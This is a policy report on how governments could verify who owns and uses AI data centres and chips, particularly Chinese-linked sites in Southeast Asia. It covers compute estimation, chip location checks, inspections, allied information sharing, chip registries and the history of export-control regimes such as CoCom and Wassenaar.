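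Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that probably runs on the same chip, with 221 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. That implies each Ascend chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, so a 384-chip system draws about 0.54 megawatts. The site being measured could power about 184 of these systems. Together they would perform 55 exaflops, as much as 56,000 H100s.

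The same site could instead hold Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ascend has about a third of a Blackwell's performance, so each rack would reach roughly 170 petaflops. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that the Huawei system uses four times as much power as the Nvidia rack, which puts the Nvidia rack at about 0.14 megawatts. The site could power some 735 of these racks, for a total of about 124 exaflops, equivalent to 125,000 H100s.

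Nvidia's equipment would thus give more than twice the compute for the same building and electricity bill. Epoch AI's estimates for real sites vary by about as much. The table adds two of these sites, Horinger and a campus in Johor, Malaysia, described in Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*.

| Equipment | H100-equivalents per 100 MW | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 48,000 | Epoch AI, Horinger |
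| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 56,000 | Calculation above |
| Nvidia H100 | 68,000 | Epoch AI, oldest Nusajaya buildings |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 125,000 | Calculation above |
| Nvidia B300 | 130,000 | Epoch AI, newest Nusajaya buildings |

The analysts would not know the exact power either. If their estimate of 100 megawatts were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the compute could range from 40,000 H100-equivalents (Huawei chips, 71 megawatts) to 175,000 (Nvidia chips, 140 megawatts). It could also be close to zero, if the halls were empty or full of ordinary web servers. Dense cooling is a hint that the halls hold AI chips. At Horinger, Epoch AI concluded that one of the three building zones was not for AI because it had too little cooling.

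Epoch AI usually narrows the range by guessing the chips from the owner and the opening date. A Google building that opened in early 2026 probably contains Google's own chips. This works less well for a shared building in Southeast Asia, where the analysts may not know whose chips are inside.

### Electricity and permit records

Permits can reveal the planned power supply before there is anything to photograph. Most American data centres need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site, so their total capacity is a fair guide to peak power. But some install much less, especially at the largest AI centres, and a company can change its plans after filing.

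A company can also ignore its permit. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had approval for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. Epoch AI therefore compares as many sources as it can find. It had six estimates of the power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

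Electricity bills would show how much power a site actually uses. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less after hours. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials had identified 137 large cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power records alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for the method.

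Metered electricity use also understates a site's capacity. Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Outsiders need the utility's cooperation to see the records. For a centre in Johor, that means asking a Malaysian company and probably the Malaysian government.

### Procurement notices and customs data

Procurement notices can identify the chips directly, as they did for C4ADS, because a public buyer often has to state what it wants. They work best for public bodies inside China. A private cloud company in Malaysia, for example, doesn't have to publish its orders. Tenders also show what a buyer asked for, which may differ from what arrived.

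Other official notices help outsiders estimate when a data centre will open. A local government reported in September 2026 that one of the Horinger buildings had passed its completion filing. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and estimated that the building would open in late December.

Suppliers of cooling units, generators and other specialised parts also know where the big projects are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using the suppliers' public statements and private documents to find undeclared centres. It says satellite or aerial images are most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

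Customs data show how many chips and servers enter a country, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate where the world's AI chips are. But the way goods are recorded can distort the count. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips, yet American customs data show 3%. Most of the chips probably arrive inside finished goods such as phones and servers, which customs officers record under other headings. UN figures overcount exports because they treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong is counted twice.

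Customs data are therefore more useful for spotting suspicious trade than for measuring compute. Where they miss smuggling, researchers have to estimate the total from other evidence. Epoch AI made one estimate from reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain and another from the dealers who resell them in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should agree. They largely do, although both depend on cases that somebody noticed.

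### Why an image shows the building but not the tenant

The Nusajaya campus in Johor is the fifth-largest by power of the AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI estimates that it has 473 megawatts of IT power and compute equivalent to 584,000 H100s, seven times as much as Horinger. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

Epoch AI writes that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much of it they use, because cloud companies often keep their contracts secret. The heat that the cooling towers remove, for example, is the same whether the chips are working for a Malaysian bank or for ByteDance.

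Company filings and press reports can help identify who owns and uses a data centre. Filings can show that a local operator is a subsidiary of a Chinese group, and press reports sometimes name a tenant. Epoch AI labels its findings on owners and users as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". It lists ByteDance as both owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab, inside China, and labels both entries "speculative".

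*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways of checking whether exported chips are where they should be and who is using them. It rates thorough checks on a buyer's identity and ownership as medium for effectiveness. These checks can expose a front company before a sale, but they don't show what happens afterwards, and they depend on what the country of registration makes public.

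Ownership records don't identify a data centre's tenants, because company registers don't record chip rentals. Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. An ownership search on a Malaysian landlord could find no Chinese owner even if a company in Hangzhou rented most of its servers.

### What sellers and operators know

Outsiders can start with chip sales. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates how many flagship chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have sold or shipped. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to show how much such counting can reveal. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unidentified owners.

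Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers can increasingly spread one training run across many sites. This works better for chips designed by American companies than for Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei has no reason to share its sales records with Washington.

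Chips also become harder to trace after the first sale. Nvidia sells to server makers and distributors, who pass machines on to many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it plans to divert the chips, although American rules forbid them to ignore warning signs. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as low in effectiveness because smugglers can forge paperwork and hide behind shell companies.

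BIS's own files have a similar gap, because they record what exporters have shipped to a buyer over the years but not what is in the building today. BIS used to require inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centres in a programme for approved operators, but the November rule abolished the programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Only the operator knows who is using the chips. Ansari lists what cloud providers already record to bill their customers, including the type of chip, the hours of use and the network traffic. Software can use such data to recognise AI training, and did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests on ten model designs. Nobody was trying to disguise the work in those tests, and the software's accuracy against a customer who does so has not been systematically measured. A customer can also split a job among several providers,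 so that no provider sees all of it.

ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented compute unless providers are required to identify their customers. The November rule gives exporters a reason to ask, but they have to rely on answers from an operator that wants the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose letting auditors compare an operator's account with the computing capacity it has provided to each customer. They rate this method medium and describe it as new to export control.

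Employees are another source of information, since an engineer who runs a server hall may know more about its tenants than any foreign agency does. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would reward people who tell BIS about illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), an announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office.

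### Chips that report their location

A chip's response time can also help show where it is. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

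Whoever controls the chip can delay its reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal travels, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could mean that it is in Shenzhen or that it is in Johor with a bad connection.

The method also depends on the key staying secret, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The 2026 study used rented chips to test an alternative that identifies each chip by the pattern of tiny delays between its parts. A substitute chip did not reproduce the pattern. The host could still switch the machine off or refuse the test, though a refusal would itself be a reason to send an inspector.

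Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks highly for effectiveness, and say they are cheap and need no access to the building. The checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They would not help with rented compute either, because the result for a chip in Johor is the same whoever is using it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of location check compulsory. Under the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and calls for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

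Companies could comply with the bill through inspections or written assurances instead of chips that report their location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman reads the text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. If officials chose written assurances, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already forge.

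The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

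The House committee approved the chip security bill a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, senators added it to a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

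### End-use checks

Inspecting a data centre in person can resolve questions that images and paperwork leave unanswered. In an end-use check, officials compare the serial numbers on the machines with those on the export records. A centre with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 eight-chip servers, so officials would normally check a random sample. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but intrusive, costly and best kept for high-risk exports.

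Inspectors can be fooled too. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with Super Micro set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace machines they had already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works, examine the labels for tampering and check the identity of everyone who shows them round. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare.

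BIS has too few resources to inspect widely, and in 2025 it had no resident officer in some of the countries that the AI Action Plan marked for more checks. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would not be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do.

They also suggest cheaper checks. Auditors could direct a live video tour of a data centre, although an operator might stage the scene or fake the video with AI. BIS could also demand at short notice that a buyer send back a few randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had already resold those chips could not comply. Avellar and Grunewald give this untried method the same high rating as a visit.

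All of these checks rely on leverage over the buyer, so a visit to a centre that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips would depend on the host government.

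## How could governments share what they find?

To learn who uses the AI chips in a Johor data centre, an investigator might need an American sales record, a Malaysian electricity bill and a Singaporean company filing. No single government holds all three. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have set up several arrangements for sharing such evidence, mostly to enforce export controls on Russia and sanctions on North Korea. None covers data centres, but each has had to deal with problems that a joint effort on Chinese AI infrastructure would also face.

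### The Five Eyes and their export-enforcement group

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom to share signals intelligence (intercepted communications). Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next ten years. But licence applications and customs declarations are held by different agencies from those that intercept communications, and these agencies formalised their cooperation only in June 2023.

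That month, delegations from the five countries met in Ottawa and founded what they now call the Export Enforcement Five, or E5. They agreed to exchange information on violations and smuggling methods and to run joint investigations, as BIS announced in *Five Eyes Partners Agree to Formalize Cooperation on Export Control Enforcement* (2023). BIS mentioned no treaty or new law, so each government seems to act under its own powers, and can hold back whatever its law protects.

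In their *Joint Statement on the Second Annual Export Enforcement Five Conference* (2024), the five governments say they exchange intelligence on shared targets, tell each other about new sanctions and additions to the Entity List, and align their lists of controlled goods. They credit this work with seizures of goods meant for Russia or its front companies, but they give no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the group has made. BIS has also posted an enforcement analyst to Canada, its first stationed abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*.

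For AI chips, the group's main weakness is its membership. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, which make the chips, memory and chipmaking machines, are not members, and neither is any host country in Southeast Asia. The group also relies heavily on BIS, which had significant staff turnover in 2025 and 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

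### The coalition against Russia and its common list

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a much larger group of governments restricted exports to Russia. The Global Export Control Coalition has 39 members: the E5 countries, the 27 states of the European Union (EU), Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. They signed no common treaty. The EU put its controls in a sanctions package, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to Russia, and Britain imposed its own restrictions, all in the same month, according to Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank.

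To decide which goods mattered most, the partners then identified the kinds of parts that Russia uses in its weapons, including electronics retrieved from the battlefield, and published them as the Common High Priority List. Each entry is a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, the classification that customs offices use worldwide. Code 8542.31, for example, covers processors and controllers. The version in BIS's *Exporting Commercial Goods*, which the E5 governments issued together in 2023, has 45 codes, and the list later grew to 50.

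The E5 governments used trade data to find the likely smugglers. They went through export records for the most sensitive codes and found three suspicious patterns among importers outside the coalition:

- The company had received no exports at all before the invasion.
- It had received exports before, but none of the sensitive goods.
- It had bought the sensitive goods before, and its purchases jumped after the invasion.

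The codes made the list easy to pass on, because they already appear on invoices, packing slips and airway bills. A customs officer or a bank clerk can check a shipment against the list without knowing anything about electronics. The E5 governments also described suspicious payments, such as many small transfers from one foreign bank account to several suppliers. The G7 countries and the EU published joint guidance for companies in September 2024, according to Mondaq's *G7 Issues Joint Guidance on Evasion of Sanctions and Export Controls*. The Philippines is outside the coalition, but its Department of Trade and Industry (2023) sent the E5 guidance to Philippine agencies and businesses.

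Banks had a stronger reason to pay attention after December 2023, when an American executive order allowed sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. India's monthly sales of one group of listed electronics to Russia rose from $1–10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. An American official had reportedly sent a warning letter to India's banking association in July, and by September the sales had fallen to $7 million. The April edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) attributes the reversal mainly to the threat of sanctions.

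### How much still reached Russia

Studies disagree about how well the controls worked. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, calculated in *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production* that Russia had imported more than $22 billion of critical components in the first ten months of 2023. According to the journalist Ben Aris, two of the institute's researchers and a colleague at Bruegel concluded in April 2024 that imports of battlefield goods were close to their pre-invasion level. By contrast, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in the July edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the value of imports of the listed goods had fallen by more than half and stayed down.

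Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and the customs records that researchers obtained unofficially became incomplete after 2023, so the newer study relies on what Russia's trading partners report. The United Arab Emirates, the source of about 5% of Russia's listed imports in 2023, publishes no product-level figures. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts evasion.

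China was the main reason the controls leaked. Its share of Russia's listed imports rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%, and in 2025 it charged Russia roughly four times what its other customers paid. But China could not replace Western processors. Hong Kong took over much of the processor trade, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that most of those chips are still Western products passing through the city.

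A similar list for AI would have to be more precise, because the customs code for processors covers both a top Nvidia chip and the cheap controller in a washing machine, and the codes for computers do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Customs offices would also need chip models or serial numbers. The E5's three patterns would still be useful, since a Malaysian company that was founded last year and suddenly imports thousands of servers deserves a closer look regardless of which code the servers are under.

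### The monitoring team for North Korea

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) is the closest existing model for an allied body that would track Chinese data centres. It continues the work of a UN panel of experts that watched for breaches of the sanctions on North Korea from 2009. The panel published 20 reports before Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. Russia was then buying North Korean weapons in breach of those sanctions. That October, eleven states founded the MSMT outside the UN: the Five Eyes countries, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

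The eleven governments created the team with a joint statement, which has no legal force. The Security Council resolutions on North Korea that the team monitors, however, bind every UN member. The team has published three reports.

| Published | Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | Military cooperation with Russia | Up to 9 million rounds of ammunition shipped to Russia in 2024 |
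| 22 October 2025 | Hacking and remote IT workers | At least $1.65 billion stolen from January to September 2025 |
| 16 September 2026 | Workers abroad | 35,600 to 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries |

The team combines what its members' governments know with open sources. *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) attributes many claims, including the figure of 9 million rounds, only to "an MSMT participating state". It also gives a lower estimate, 4.2 million to 5.8 million rounds over a longer period, from the Open Source Centre, a research group. The two counts cover somewhat different ammunition, and readers can check only the lower one. For the report on hacking, the team also used intelligence from private companies, according to *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) by 38 North, a website that specialises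 in North Korea.

The team has since added a step that would suit data centres. Before it published *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it sent its findings to 35 governments and gave them a chance to respond. The report included replies that contained new information or described action against the workers, and the team offered to publicise the efforts of countries that investigate. A host government might well prefer a private warning about a data centre to reading about it in the press.

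Sanctions followed within six weeks. In October 2026 the EU sanctioned three people and four organisations, Australia two people and two organisations, and the United States ten people and one organisation, according to Segye Ilbo's *한·미 등 11개국·EU, 北 비핵화·대북제재 이행 촉구*. The eleven states and the EU said the sanctions built on the team's reporting, according to A News's *EU, US, allies urges North Korea to abandon nuclear, missile programs* (2026). Ten more European countries, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, promised to follow the EU's sanctions, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026).

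An effect on North Korea itself is harder to find. By the American government's count, North Korean hackers stole another $400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months after the report on hacking (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026).

### Doubts about the team's authority

Some Security Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body the Council appoints, according to the *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The organisation suggests admitting more members to the team and explaining more about how it operates. North Korea called the findings on its workers illegal and rejected any third-party investigation, as The Korea Times reported in *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*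 (2026).

When the team began work, 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) listed several ways it might fail. Members that trade heavily with China might go easy on Chinese violators for fear of retaliation. The old panel included Russian and Chinese experts, who often obstructed its work, but findings they accepted were harder to dismiss. Neutral governments might ignore the new team's requests because they had little interest in the issue and did not want to side with the West. Multinational companies would probably listen more closely because they wanted to avoid penalties.

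The fear about China has not fully come true so far. In its report on North Korean workers, the team named China as the largest host, with an estimated 20,000 to 70,000, and said that about 10,000 more had arrived in the year to January 2026. Germany, Japan and South Korea, which all trade heavily with China, were among the states that approved the report.

An allied body monitoring China's data centres abroad would lack the international legal basis that the team has. The Security Council told every country to send North Korean workers home by 2019, so the team can call their presence a violation wherever it finds them. No international rule forbids Malaysia from hosting an Alibaba data centre or Indonesia from filling one with Huawei chips. The body could report breaches of American export law, which the host may not recognise, or it could describe who owns and supplies each centre and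 leave the judgement to others. Neutral governments would probably find the description easier to accept, but it would not oblige them to act.

### What the law and the partners' interests rule out

A government that receives intelligence usually may not pass it on without the consent of the agency that collected it. If an intercepted message showed that a Chinese military contractor was renting servers in Johor, Washington could quickly tell London, but telling Kuala Lumpur, where officials could inspect the building, might expose the source. The MSMT protects sources by publishing claims without saying which state made them, but a sceptical host government then has no way to test those claims.

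Commercial secrets limit publication more than private sharing. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS must keep licence applications, which list buyers, quantities and prices, from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. A data-centre operator in Johor, which competes with Amazon and Oracle, may also fear that giving its customer list to American officials will help its American rivals.

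Privacy law restricts only part of what governments might want to share. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers data about people, not companies, so Finnish officials could tell Washington how many chips ByteDance rents in Finland without breaching it. The names and login records of the engineers who use those chips are personal data, and sending them outside the EU requires a legal basis. Investigators can often identify the company renting the chips without that data.

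The partners also need different amounts of proof. BIS can put a company on the Entity List when officials have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it threatens American security or foreign policy. An EU sanctions listing has to hold up in the EU's courts, which have struck down listings for lack of evidence. A criminal prosecutor has to meet an even higher standard. An entry in a register of PLA suppliers, which was enough for Strider to record a military tie, might persuade an American official to look further but probably wouldn't convince a European judge. The partners could address this by publishing how certain each finding is, as Epoch AI does with its labels for owners and users.

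The governments with the most useful evidence are often outside the groups that share intelligence. India and the United Arab Emirates both mattered in the Russian case, but neither belongs to the E5, the export-control coalition or the MSMT. Nor does Malaysia, the most important host of Chinese-rented chips. Malaysia's exports of listed mechanical and optical parts to Russia reached $20 million in August 2024, then fell to less than $1 million in most months of 2025. Risinger and colleagues do not explain the fall, but it shows that such trade can shrink quickly in a country that never joined the coalition.

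Such countries may also lack the staff to use what the allies publish. 38 North criticised the MSMT's report on hacking because readers had to connect scattered case studies themselves, which is hard for a small agency. A list of buildings, owners and suspected chip types would be easier to use than a long narrative report.

### Proposals for a chip registry

Governments could also record who holds each top AI chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies give every such chip a unique identity and log each transfer from manufacture to disposal. The registry would cover only about 1 in 400,000 of the world's chips. It could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

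Six companies would be enough to count the chips but too few to follow them through the chain of resellers. A registry most needs to trace the chips whose owners Epoch AI could not identify.

Belfield's next step would partly address this by making the last recorded holder responsible for any chip that goes missing. A server maker would have to get the next holder into the registry or answer for the chips itself, even if it did not know that a reseller planned to divert them. Auditors would then check machines at random. If a buyer had secretly resold 5% of a large stock of servers, a random sample of 60 would include at least one missing machine about 95% of the time. This assumes the inspectors can recognise a dummy server.

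The registry would be the first phase of Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would collect and share aggregated information about data centres and large cloud-computing jobs in their territory. Later, an International AI Agency, similar to the body that inspects nuclear plants, would check whether countries regulate advanced AI properly, and those that fell short could not import the best chips. Belfield concedes that the plan would encourage smuggling, deepen tension with China and look unfair to states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The unfairness could make the plan fail, because the allies need these countries to cooperate.

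*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global registry as part of a system for halting dangerous AI training. Such a registry could cover Huawei's Ascend chips, which an allied one would miss. But China would have to join, and it is unlikely to join a scheme that its rivals use to monitor Chinese companies.

### A registry or published findings

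A registry would be of little use against some of the cases that worry Strider and SCSP most. It would not list a Chinese-owned data centre in Jakarta that runs on Ascend chips, or show who was renting the American chips in a Malaysian one. It would be most useful against diversion, especially if Congress requires location verification for chips.

Published findings from open sources can cover any building, whoever made the chips inside. The Trade Integrity Project's *Monitoring Military and Dual-Use Trade with Russia* covers 393,000 shipments of listed goods to Russia, worth $4.7 billion, using public and whistleblower data that the project gives to governments and companies. Nobody needs a security clearance to use this kind of data, and a company that objects to an entry can dispute it. Publication also warns the target, which can move its business to a new shell company before officials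 act. This matters less for a data centre than for a shipment of chips, because the building can't move, although its tenant can.

For Chinese-owned and Chinese-equipped centres, an open database like Epoch AI's looks like the better place to start. Host governments could get advance notice, as they do from the MSMT. This approach needs no new law or Chinese consent. Tracking rented American chips, however, requires confidential records, and BIS will soon have more of these because of the November 2026 rule. BIS could tell Malaysian officials the total amount of American compute that Chinese companies rent in their country without naming any operator or customer.

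## What do existing export-control agreements cover, and what do they miss?

Even if American and Malaysian officials agreed about who was using a data centre in Johor, one of their governments would still need a legal power to act. For most governments, that power is the export licence. Western states have coordinated their licences since the start of the Cold War, mainly by agreeing on lists of goods to control. These lists work well for physical goods such as chips, but badly for rental contracts, joint research papers or software installed years ago.

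### CoCom and the Toshiba case

In 1949 the United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It was not based on a treaty. By the end its 17 members were every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Its controls also applied to China, and for a time they were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the stricter controls in 1957.

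The members kept three common lists, for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. A government that wanted to allow the sale of one of the more sensitive items to the bloc had to ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could veto. The United States could therefore block a Dutch company's sale by objecting in Paris.

The veto could only stop sales that governments knew about. From 1982, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, shipped the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers by moving along nine axes at once, although CoCom's rules allowed only two. The company told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model, and the ministry accepted the paperwork. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the computer controls.

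In 1985, a former employee of the trading company that handled Toshiba Machine's sale of propeller-milling machines to the Soviet Union reported the sale to CoCom. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine about it, accepted its denial and dropped the matter until American officials pressed them. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter, and the Pentagon blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines harder to track. Other analysts doubted that the machines explained much of the change, since Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived.

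CoCom had no inspectors or penalties of its own. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, for a deal worth around $17 million. Congress went much further, banning the subsidiary's products from the United States for three years and shutting the parent company out of American government contracts for the same period. Japan also raised its own penalties. Fear of losing the American market probably did more to change company behaviour than anything CoCom could do. The false model number in the licence application closely resembles the copied serial labels in the Super Micro case.

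### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and its members wanted Russia to join the successor agreement. That successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Ukraine, Russia and every EU state except Cyprus. China is not a member, and neither are Taiwan, where TSMC makes the best AI chips, or Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, where many of those chips end up.

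A new item gets onto the common list in four steps:

1. A member proposes a technical description, with a threshold such as a speed or a power level.
2. The Experts Group, which the Netherlands chairs, negotiates the wording over the year. It considers whether countries outside the arrangement sell the item, whether governments can really control it, and whether a customs officer could recognise it from the description.
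3. The annual plenary in Vienna, usually in December, adopts the change if no member objects.
4. Each member writes the change into its own law.

All this can take up to three years even when things go well, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

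The members share a list of controlled goods, but under the founding document each government alone decides whether to license an export. When members refuse licences for buyers outside the arrangement, they report the refusals to one another, in a summary twice a year for ordinary dual-use goods and case by case within 60 days for sensitive ones. Another member may still approve the same sale, a practice known as backfill, but must tell the rest if the refusal is less than three years old. For example, if Germany refused to license a listed laser for a Malaysian buyer and Italy approved the sale within three years, Italy would only have to notify the other members.

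Refusal reports would help anyone tracking suspicious buyers, because a company that several governments have turned down deserves attention. But Russia, as a member, is entitled to the same reports. The founding document also rules out explicitly targeting Chinese data centres, since it states that Wassenaar "will not be directed against any state or group of states."

### Russia's veto

Russia can block any addition to the list under the consensus rule, and the law firm Akin writes in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) that Russia has consistently done so since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) attributes the small number of changes agreed in 2024 to difficulties in reaching agreement "as a result of the behaviour of Russia".

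Russia has a direct interest in blocking additions to the Wassenaar list. The EU's dual-use list draws on that list, and the EU bans exports to Russia of everything on its dual-use list, so each addition also widens the embargo. Removing Russia from the arrangement would be hard because members also decide membership by consensus.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still make routine updates to its control lists. At the December 2025 plenary, they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer matter militarily. The chair's statement mentions no change on AI chips. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) shows that many of the changes that reached the EU list in 2026 from Wassenaar and its sister bodies loosened the rules. For example, battery cells now need a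 licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. The next plenary is due in December 2026 under South Korea's chairmanship.

The older entries for computers also fit AI poorly. They use a measure that counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientific simulations need. AI chips get most of their speed from calculations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, so the measure leaves out the performance that makes them valuable.

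Washington has also contributed to the drift. Benson and Linafelter (2026) report in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* that BIS has restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut their contact with foreign governments. Many of the experts who negotiated past deals have left. Their absence would also be a problem for any alternative to Wassenaar, which would still need people to negotiate the thresholds.

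### The same rules without a common vote

Like-minded members get around the veto by agreeing on the technical text among themselves and then each adopting it as a national control. Diplomats call this informal approach "Wassenaar minus one". It keeps the arrangement's expertise and drafting habits, but each state can drop out at any time.

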